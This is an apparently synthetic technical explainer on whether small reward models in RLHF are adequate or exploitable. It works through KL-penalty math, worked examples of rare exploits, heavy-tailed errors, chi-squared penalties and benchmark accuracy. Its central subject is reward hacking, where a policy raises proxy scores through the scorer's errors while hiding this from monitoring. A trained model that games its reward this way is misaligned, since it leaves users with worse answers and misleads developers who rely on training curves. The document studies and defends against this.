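# Small Reward Models in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Telling an Adequate Model from an Exploitable One

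## Small reward models and the two explanations of a good result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score, and further training adjusts the language model to raise that score. Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the language model it trains, or smaller than the best reward model they could have used, and the results often look good. A single successful run could mean either that the small reward model captures enough of what people want, or that it contains errors the language model never reached because a penalty in the training objective held it close to its starting point.

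### The training loop

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate answers written by people, and a frozen copy of this starting model is the reference policy.

The human judgements come as preference pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number r(x, y). To connect these numbers to choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers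 answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the loss −ln σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), averaged over pairs in which people chose a over b. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the model predicts the human choice with probability 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pairwise data can only determine differences in reward, because adding five points to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

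The policy then generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The reward r is a proxy because it only stands in for what people want. The gold standard is the measure that researchers treat as the truth in a given study, such as human judgement or a checkable result. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and the KL coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used λ = 0.02. They added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which further training raises the proxy score while the gold score stalls or falls.

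KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives A 90% of the time. A policy that gives each answer half the time has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A policy that always gives B has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the reference policy gave B only one time in a million, always giving B would have a divergence of 13.8 nats, and a KL penalty with coefficient λ = 0.02 would subtract 0.28 points from the reward.

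### Why developers keep reward models small

The reward model has to score every answer the policy samples. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 episodes, each with one answer to one prompt. A pass through a network takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so scoring those answers with a reward model of 175 billion parameters would take about 29 times the computation of scoring them with one of 6 billion. Memory grows in the same proportion, from 12 gigabytes to 350 at 16 bits per weight. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also needs a value function (a network that predicts the reward an answer will earn). They built it as a copy of the reward model, so a larger reward model would also have meant a larger value function.

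They settled on a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion reward model could reach a lower validation loss, meaning it could predict human choices better. But its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function, and using it would have required far more compute for reinforcement learning. They add that the 6-billion models "led to equally strong PPO models" in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. This is an early example of the inference at issue, that the small reward model was good enough because the policies seemed no worse for it, even though it was probably a worse predictor of people's choices.

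The argument from stability is now somewhat weaker, because many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average, so it needs no value function. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a striking example. Its developers trained reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters and used the largest to train policies of only 8 and 14 billion, with λ set to zero. They judged that larger reward models handle answers unlike those in their training data better, and that the smaller models' scores depended more on an answer's style than on its overall quality. They evidently thought the larger model worth the extra computation, although it had to score about 820,000 answers over the course of training (about 800 steps, with 128 prompts a step and eight answers a prompt).

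Amazon, by contrast, used a reward model much smaller than the policy. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of 106 billion parameters against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model of 8 billion, which they chose to keep the recipe open and reproducible. These parameter counts overstate the saving in computation, because the policy is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 12 billion parameters for any one token. The reward model has a thirteenth of the policy's parameters but needs about two thirds of its computation per token. Current practice thus includes reward models both much smaller and much larger than the policy, so "small" needs a stated point of comparison.

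### Four ways to make a reward model smaller

A reward model is called compressed here if a larger alternative was available. The most common way to get one is to train a smaller base model on the same preference pairs with the same loss. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the reward model's size in this way while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. The coefficients of their fitted gold-score curves changed smoothly with size. Within the range they tried, then, reward models did not stop working at any particular size, so a developer cannot expect to find a threshold and stay above it.

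A second route is distillation, in which a large reward model, or a language model acting as judge, labels pairs of answers and a smaller student learns to reproduce the labels. The standard laboratory set-up for studying overoptimization works the same way. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a large reward model replaces human feedback and a smaller one imitates it. This set-up is meant to simulate human judgement cheaply, but it also shows what a distilled student would do under training pressure, with the teacher as gold standard. A student inherits its teacher's errors and adds its own wherever it copies the teacher imperfectly. If the two agree on a fixed set of answers, that shows only that they agree on those answers.

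Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) applied four 4-bit methods to reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that between 1.1% and 12.3% of verdicts changed on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. Small models were affected most, because more of their verdicts are close calls. In one model family, under one of the methods, about 25% of the 0.6-billion model's comparisons were close enough to a tie that rounding noise could change them, against 7% for the 8-billion model. A developer therefore can't judge the effect of quantization separately from the choice of model size.

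It is less clear whether the new errors are exploitable. Shewale and colleagues also had reward models choose between one correct solution to a mathematics problem and three wrong ones written to persuade. In one family, simple rounding to 4 bits made the four smaller models they tested easier to fool, with 146 choices changing for the worse and 54 for the better. A different 4-bit format made a second family harder to fool (13 worse, 41 better). Compression changed which errors the models made, but whether it made them easier to fool depended on the model and the method.

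In all these experiments, the reward model chose among existing answers. Searches of the preprint literature found no study that trains a policy by reinforcement learning against a pruned or quantized reward model, though one may exist. *QeRL* (2025) reports good results from quantization in reinforcement learning, but it quantizes the policy and takes its reward from a fixed rule, so it does not fill this gap. What is known about training a policy against a compressed reward model therefore comes from reward models that were built on smaller base models or distilled from a larger reward model. Applying those findings to pruned or quantized reward models is a guess.

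### The two explanations, stated exactly

The first explanation, that the small reward model is sufficient, is a claim about a comparison, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) provides a convenient way to state it. For a given reference policy, prompt distribution and KL budget K, the maximum divergence allowed from the reference policy, training seeks the policy with the highest proxy reward within that budget, and R(K) is that policy's gold reward. In the pattern that Gao and colleagues found, R(K) at first rises roughly as √K, then declines beyond some point K*.

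Now draw the curve twice, once for policies trained on the small reward model and once for policies trained on a larger one. The small model is sufficient at budget K if

R_small(k) ≥ R_large(k) − ε for every k up to K

where ε is the largest loss that the developer is willing to ignore. Suppose the two curves run together up to 10 nats, after which the small model's curve turns down at 15 and the large model's at 30. The small model is then sufficient at a budget of 10 and badly insufficient at 25. To call it adequate without naming a budget is to leave the claim unfinished.

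The claim is also incomplete without the prompts, because the same reward model can be usable on one set of prompts and not on another. Chang and colleagues tried their 8-billion-parameter reward model on several prompt collections. On prompts from HelpSteer3, a varied public dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They got the result they wanted with a filtered set of prompts from HH-RLHF, an older public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

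Whether a reward model is adequate also depends on the policy. A more capable policy can write persuasive wrong answers that a weaker one would almost never produce, so a reward model that worked well with the weaker policy may fail with the stronger one.

The larger reward model in the comparison can also be wrong. After training against the 72-billion-parameter reward model of *Nemotron-Cascade*, the 8-billion-parameter thinking policy gained 18.2 points on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges open-ended answers, but lost 20.8 points on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes this partly to a conflict between the qualities the reward model favoured and strict obedience to constraints. A small reward model that matched the large one exactly would have had the same conflict.

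The second explanation is hidden exploitability. The small reward model scores some answers above better ones, and the policy could come to produce these worse answers. Either the policy has not yet moved towards them at the present budget, or it has and the chosen measurements miss it. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so an error is harmless if no feasible amount of training would bring it within reach. The errors that matter are those that more steps, a lower λ or a different set of prompts would expose. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the penalty as narrowing what the policy can explore. This is the penalty's purpose, but it also leaves the reward model's behaviour outside that narrow region untested.

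The two explanations can both be true. A reward model can be sufficient at 10 nats and have serious errors that only matter at 20, and a developer who never intends to go past 10 might reasonably not care. The explanations conflict only when the policy is already exploiting the errors undetected, because then the gold score is worse than it looks. The developer wants to know how well the good result will generalize to a longer run, a stronger policy, or new prompts.

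The signs that developers usually check do not show which explanation is correct. In *Rufus-Air*, the proxy score rose during training, and so did the policy's win rate against an older GPT-4, as judged by a language model that had no part in the training. The win rate went from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These gains are evidence of improvement, at least by that judge's standard, but they do not show that the reward model was sufficient, because the ablations that Chang and colleagues describe for this stage vary the prompts and not the reward model's size. They also do not show what would happen if the policy moved further from its starting point. The released checkpoint comes from iteration 29 of the run, and stopping early limits how far a policy can move, whatever the value of λ.

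The optimiser works to raise the proxy score, which rises whether the policy is writing better answers or reward hacking (gaining proxy reward through the reward model's errors). Chang and colleagues also tracked the score on prompts outside the training set, but with the same Skywork model as scorer. This can show whether the gain carries over to new prompts, but it cannot reveal an error in the scorer, because the error would carry over too.

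Low KL divergence does not rule out reward hacking, though it is a more tempting reassurance. In the two-answer example, raising the probability of a bad answer from one in a million to one in a thousand makes it a thousand times more common, yet the divergence, which is an average, is only about 0.006 nats. KL can even fall as reward hacking begins, which would reassure someone watching for a policy that strays too far. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning, reports such a drop in one of its training runs.

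Reading samples helps when the exploit is gibberish, but a policy that stays near its reference policy remains as fluent as the reference, whatever the reward model's faults. In other runs from the same work, the policy learned to output a single correct reasoning step and stop, and that step received a high score. A reader checking those samples for false statements or broken language would have found neither, even though the answers did not finish the problem.

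## How a KL penalty can conceal a reward model's errors

For a fully optimized policy, a short formula gives the effect of the KL penalty on every answer, including those the reward model overrates. It explains why answers that exploit a serious error can be rare at one value of λ and make up nearly all of the policy's output at half that value.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

Take a single prompt x. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of answer y and π_ref(y) for the reference policy's. Now multiply each reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/λ), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

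π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z

Writing out KL(π ‖ π*) and rearranging gives, for any policy π,

E_π[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = λ ln Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) assume that training produces this reweighted reference policy. They call this a simplifying assumption, since a real run can stop short of the optimum.

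Z cancels when one compares two answers a and b, which leaves a ratio that He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, derive for image generators:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ)

Each extra point of proxy reward multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/λ), whether or not the answer deserves the point. Raising λ therefore suppresses a rare, excellent answer exactly as much as a rare exploit with the same score.

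Suppose that the reference policy produces some exploit with probability 0.0001, and that the reward model scores it one point above every other answer.

| λ | Factor applied to the exploit's odds | Share of answers with the exploit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 786 | 7.3% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 9.2 |

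The exploit's share reaches one half at λ = 1/ln(9,999), or about 0.109. A developer who trained at λ = 0.2 would see a policy that had barely moved and an exploit in one answer out of 68. The developer would have no indication from that run that halving λ would make the exploit the usual answer.

Checking the reward model beforehand would probably not reveal the problem either. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a setting of this kind, in which a few rare answers are worth −1 but the reward model scores them above the good answer, which is worth 0. With the numbers used here, the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.0004. If a developer had people judge 1,000 of those answers, the sample would have a 90% chance of containing no exploit.

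Labelling more samples from the reference policy helps only slowly. Suppose the exploit consists of 100 different answers, each with a reference probability of one in a million, and that labelling an answer corrects the reward model's score for that answer only. After 700,000 labelled samples, about half of the 100 would still be unlabelled, and at λ = 0.1 they would make up about half of the trained policy's output. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that roughly 1,500 labels would be enough, with 95% probability, if the samples came from what they call the envelope distribution, which is the policy already trained against the proxy, with extra weight on its rarer answers. In their experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, corrections based on envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while corrections based on the starting model's samples did not.

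### How much error a KL budget allows

The example was deliberately chosen as a bad case, and a general result points the other way. Let g be the gold reward, on the same scale as r, and let d = r − g be the reward model's error, with mean d̄ under the reference policy. The error matters only if training raises its mean above d̄, since a constant error changes no rankings.

Assume that the error is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy with parameter σ, which means that for every number t

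E_ref[exp(t(d − d̄))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2)

Roughly, large errors must be about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The identity derived above, with λ = 1 and any function f in place of r, gives E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(f)]. Put f = t(d − d̄), let K be the KL budget, and divide by a positive t:

E_π[d] − d̄ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the inequality becomes

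E_π[d] − d̄ ≤ σ√(2K)

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses this argument to bound the gain in gold reward, but it also applies to the error. The mean error can rise by at most σ at 0.5 nats, 2σ at 2 nats, and 4σ at 8 nats. These bounds hold for every policy within the KL budget, regardless of how the optimiser searches.

The bound is also a worst case. Suppose that gold reward and error are independent and normally distributed over the reference policy's answers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Training to the optimum at 8 nats then raises the proxy score by 4.47 points, of which 3.58 are real improvement and 0.89 are error, where the bound permits up to 2. In this benign case, a less accurate reward model wastes some of the KL budget but never makes the policy worse.

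The preference data also limits the gold reward. In the model analysed in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, M comparisons can support a gold gain of at most σ_g√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however large the KL budget. Here σ_g is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, this limit applies once the budget exceeds about 8.7 nats, and ten times as much data would raise that threshold by only 2.3 nats. The bound on the error has no such limit, so a budget well above the threshold allows more error but no more gold reward.

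When exploits are rare, the standard deviation of the errors on a test set can badly underestimate σ. Suppose the exploit from the table is worth −1, so that the reward model overrates it by 2 points, and every other error is zero. The standard deviation of the error under the reference policy is then 0.02. With this value as σ, the bound at 5.7 nats would limit the rise in mean error to 0.07 points, but the actual rise at λ = 0.1 is 1.38 points. The bound itself is sound, but it requires a σ that meets the sub-Gaussian condition, and the smallest such σ here is about 0.47, or 23 times the standard deviation. This σ depends on the rare answers that a test set drawn from the reference policy is likely to miss.

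### Heavy tails

For some error distributions no σ satisfies the condition, and then a small KL divergence gives no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

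Their construction takes the answers that score above some high threshold T and raises their combined probability to 1/T, which adds about one point or more to the mean score. Suppose the reference policy exceeds a score of T with probability 1/T³. With T = 1,000, the construction raises a probability of one in a billion to one in a thousand, and the KL divergence is about 0.013 nats. With T = 1,000,000, the divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats, and the mean score still rises by at least a point. Light tails prevent the divergence from becoming this small. If the probability of exceeding T were exp(−T), the extreme answers would be so much rarer that the same gain would require a divergence of about 1 nat at either threshold.

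If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and the gold reward is light-tailed, the proxy score can rise without limit while the gold reward stays the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error and the gold reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then lowering λ makes the gold reward grow without limit too.

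Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. A policy that gave the best sequence they found in 1% of its answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, so this particular exploit isn't worth pursuing. These results make light-tailed error likely for the two models but don't establish it, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and the tests measured reward rather than error. The models also differ in more than size, so comparing them cannot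 show whether compression makes the tails heavier.

Light-tailed errors can also lead to overoptimization if they depend on an answer's quality. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, which a theorem by Kwa and colleagues rules out when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related. They describe a case in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies widely among middling answers and not at all among very good ones. Selecting for an extreme proxy score then picks out middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and the gold reward stops rising. A small reward model could easily have this problem if its errors varied most on plausible, mediocre answers, and its average error would still look fine.

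The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist at low KL, but training might never find them. Kwa and colleagues say that under an ordinary penalty, the KL divergence would more likely grow along with the reward. A bounded reward function removes the problem, though clipping the scores can create new errors if some answers really are far better than others.

### Exploits on a few prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide an exploit even when all the reward model's errors are modest and bounded. Suppose that on 1% of prompts the policy raises an answer's probability from 0.1%, its value under the reference model, to 100%, and changes nothing elsewhere. The divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, on each affected prompt, but only 0.07 nats averaged over all prompts. Nobody would notice that in a run where ordinary improvements add several nats.

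The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalized objective has a separate optimum for each prompt. At λ = 0.1, an advantage of 1.15 points is enough to raise an answer's probability from 0.1% to 99% on the prompts where the exploit works. The average proxy score then rises by only about 0.01 points. If each exploited answer is a point worse than the one it replaced, the average gold reward falls by about 0.01 as well. Neither change would stand out on a training curve, but a user who asked one of the affected questions would get the bad answer nearly every time. Plotting the KL divergence for each prompt would show where the policy has changed most, although a large divergence can also mean that the policy has learned something useful on that prompt.

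### When unused errors do not matter

A developer can fairly reply that users interact with the policy, not the reward model, so if the policy stays within its KL budget, an error it never uses does them no harm. At λ = 0.2, the exploit in the table lowers gold reward by about 0.015 points on average, which may be acceptable given the improvements from the same run. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early, and no one thinks a run has failed because it would have gone wrong with more training.

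This reply is right, but only as a claim that the reward model is sufficient at a given budget. It is weaker where a single bad answer does serious damage, because even a 1.5% rate may be unacceptable. It also depends on the developer keeping the same setup. The table below starts from the exploit's 1.5% share at λ = 0.2 and changes one thing at a time, without altering the reward model.

| Change | Share of answers with the exploit |
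|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| Lower λ to 0.1 | 69% |
| Reset the reference policy once and train again at λ = 0.2 | 69% |
| Draw 64 answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score | 61% |
| Train a new policy whose reference probability for the exploit is 0.001 | 13% |
| Use prompts on which the reference probability is 0.01 | 60% |

Resetting the reference policy means replacing it with a recent copy of the policy in training, so that the penalty starts again from zero. He and colleagues do this periodically because a fixed reference policy increasingly restricts a policy that has improved beyond it. But resetting lets errors accumulate. If each round reaches its optimum, the second round multiplies the odds by exp(r/λ) again, so two rounds at λ = 0.2 produce the same policy as one round at λ = 0.1. The KL readings would not reveal this, because they would be 0.06 nats in the first round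 and 2.3 in the second, while the final policy is 5.7 nats from the original reference policy.

He and colleagues pair their resets with a second safeguard, applying the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images in each batch that the proxy ranks far higher than two other reward models do. They report that the full method reduces reward hacking. Resets can therefore work when something else checks the scores, but the evidence comes from image generation and from using the safeguards together.

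Best-of-n sampling from the trained policy can make a rare exploit common, which is easy to overlook because the sampling involves no further training. The exploit has the highest proxy score, so best-of-n sampling selects it whenever it appears among the n answers. If each answer has a 1.5% chance of being the exploit, it appears in 21% of sets of 16 answers and 62% of sets of 64.

The table has no row for more training steps because the formula describes a policy that has already reached its optimum. More steps matter when a run stops before that point. At λ = 0.1, a run could stop with the exploit in 2% of answers and look as safe as a finished run at λ = 0.2, although further training would raise that share to 69%. With λ = 0, as in the *Nemotron-Cascade* runs, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, and only the limits of the training run keep the policy from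 reaching it.

### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence is lenient towards rare exploits because it averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). At λ = 0.1 the policy produces the exploit about 6,900 times as often as the reference policy does, but the logarithm of 6,900 is only 8.8. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1

As λ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the exploit's KL divergence rises from 0.06 to 5.7, about 100-fold. Its chi-squared divergence rises from 2.1 to about 4,730, more than 2,000-fold.

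Chi-squared divergence also removes the difficulty with σ, because its bound uses the ordinary standard deviation and assumes nothing about the tails except that this standard deviation is finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rise in mean error is at most the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy multiplied by √χ². For the exploit at λ = 0.1, this bound is 0.02 × 68.8, or 1.38 points, which equals the actual rise.

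Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a guarantee on this inequality. They call a proxy correlated if its scores have a positive correlation ρ with the gold reward over the reference policy's behaviour. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in its own standard deviations. Then

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

With ρ = 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1 must have raised the gold reward by at least half a standard deviation. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the gold reward might have dropped. Based on the formula, one could subtract a penalty of s√(1 − ρ²) · √χ² from the proxy reward during training, where s is the proxy's standard deviation.

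The exploit shows how the two penalties differ. Let both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's answers. The exploit is so rare that ρ is about 0.9998, which gives a suggested coefficient of 0.02 for the chi-squared penalty. Moving 69% of the output to the exploit would gain 0.69 points of proxy reward. The KL penalty at λ = 0.1 would be 0.57, so the move would still increase the penalized reward. The chi-squared penalty would be 1.38, which is more than the gain.

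However, the developer has to know the true correlation, ρ, and rare errors make it hard to estimate, just as they do with σ. A developer whose test sample contained no exploit would estimate a correlation of 1 and a coefficient of zero, which would switch the penalty off.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on language models by training against a small reward model and using a larger one as the gold standard. The reference policy had a gold score of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94 (medians over five runs). Both penalties clearly prevented the collapse, but the difference between them is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficient for each penalty by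 gold reward, which a developer without a gold standard couldn't do.

A comparison with a policy trained directly on the larger reward model would have been useful, but the researchers left it out because they found that, with enough training, a policy could exploit that model too.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that this method trusts one fixed proxy when many different gold rewards could have the same correlation with it. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Write P for the proxy gain in standard deviations. Their guarantee, with the gold gain again in standard deviations, is

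gold gain ≥ ρP − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − P²)

For ρ = 0.8, P = 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, this gives 0.8, whereas the earlier formula gave 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the values are −0.24 and −0.25, respectively. The improvement over the earlier formula is therefore largest when the policy has changed little more than its proxy gain required.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on a language model, using a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters and a gold reward model with 8 billion, which stood in for the true reward. They report a better worst-case reward than the earlier method, with competitive gold reward. Some advantage in worst-case reward is to be expected, because their method optimizes for it. They had to choose ρ by trying several values, and settled on 0.4 for the language model.

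Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the earlier method, which estimates the ratio π/π_ref with a separate network. In the original implementation, that network was not trained for long enough, so policies in some of the test environments still reached situations that the reference policy rarely or never visits, which the penalty should have strongly discouraged. Training the network for longer considerably reduced these visits. In two other environments, a pandemic simulator and a blood-glucose simulator, the network detected no such visits for any policy, but they could not rule out that it had missed them.

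## What accuracy on fixed test pairs shows

The KL formulas assume the reward model's errors are known. The least compute-intensive way to estimate those errors is to hold back some preference pairs and count how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. This share is the model's accuracy, which would be 50% for random guessing. Measuring it takes one pass over a few thousand answers and no reinforcement learning. A full training run would be a better test, but as Frick, Li and colleagues note in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2025), it is too expensive to repeat for every candidate.

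### The benchmarks

Accuracies measured on different pairs aren't comparable, so developers mostly report scores on public benchmarks. The best known is RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built from 2,985 prompts in chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Leading reward models now score above 90%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing on those would be right 25% of the time. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version.

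One of its six domains, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model loses marks if it scores one correct answer far above another. In training at λ = 0.1, a one-point advantage for "violet" over "red" multiplies the odds of "violet" by about 22,000, and the policy would practically stop naming other colours.

### Small models with high scores

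Liu, Zeng and colleagues make the strongest recent claim for small reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). They trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million curated preference pairs and compared them with larger public models on seven benchmarks. The table shows their Qwen3-based models and the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The "hard" column, from *RM-Bench* (2024), covers pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

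| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Ties | RM-Bench, hard | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 34.0 | 54.8 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 48.7 | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-V2, 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 54.0 | 73.8 |

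The 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher average score than a model about 40 times its size. But the two had different training data, so the comparison mainly shows how much good data can help. The Skywork models share their training data, so comparing them with each other is more useful to a developer deciding whether to use a smaller base model. Going from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion lowers the score by 8.5 points on RewardBench, 16.9 on RewardBench 2 and 38.9 on Ties.

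The same reduction in model size lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points on RM-Bench's easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, but by 15.3 points on the hard pairs. The small model's extra errors are therefore mostly on pairs where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, which is worrying because a policy can easily change its style.

Amazon used the 8-billion-parameter model in the table for *Rufus-Air*. It scores 49.1% on RewardBench 2's precise instruction following test, where guessing gets 25%. The low score could have been a warning of the drop in instruction following that Amazon saw with the HelpSteer3 prompts, although it doesn't establish what caused the drop.

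*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) uses even smaller models, built from bidirectional language models, which read a whole text at once instead of predicting it word by word. With 400 million parameters, they are competitive with models over 175 times larger, or about 70 billion parameters, but the paper claims this only for RewardBench's reasoning and safety categories.

### Agreement with a teacher

For a distilled reward model, the developer can also measure how often it picks the same answer as its teacher. This can show changes from distillation that accuracy hides. Two reward models that each get 93% of pairs right can disagree on as many as 14% of pairs, if their mistakes are on different pairs. If a student agrees with its teacher on 95% of pairs, and the teacher is right on 90%, the student's accuracy must be between 85% and 95%.

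Measuring agreement with the teacher requires no human labels, so a developer can do it on a million fresh samples. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would then appear about 100 times, but the developer couldn't detect it from disagreements if the teacher shared it.

Matching the order of the teacher's scores isn't enough, either. A student could rank every pair as its teacher does but double every difference in score. Agreement would be perfect, but the student's optimal policy would be the same as the teacher's at half the λ, because the optimum depends only on r/λ. Developers should therefore also compare the size of the score differences. No published study seems to have tested how well agreement with a teacher predicts the result of training, so the case for measuring agreement rests on reasoning like this.

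### Why high accuracy leaves room for exploits

Suppose a reward model badly overrates 0.1% of a policy's answers. A random pair of the policy's answers includes at least one of these with probability 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%, which comes to six pairs in a test set the size of RewardBench. Getting all six wrong would lower accuracy by 0.2 points, less than half the standard error of a 93% score.

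Best-of-1000 sampling, however, has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of drawing at least one overrated answer, and it picks such an answer if that answer has the highest score. The KL divergence is only about 5.9 nats, by the usual formula ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put this in general form. Rank the possible answers to a prompt by proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average gold reward at rank u. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is then

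V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1. With n = 64, nearly half of it falls on the top 1% of answers. If two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ, their best-of-n results can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the full range of gold reward. If they differ only in the top 0.1%, this limit is 1.6% of the range at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000.

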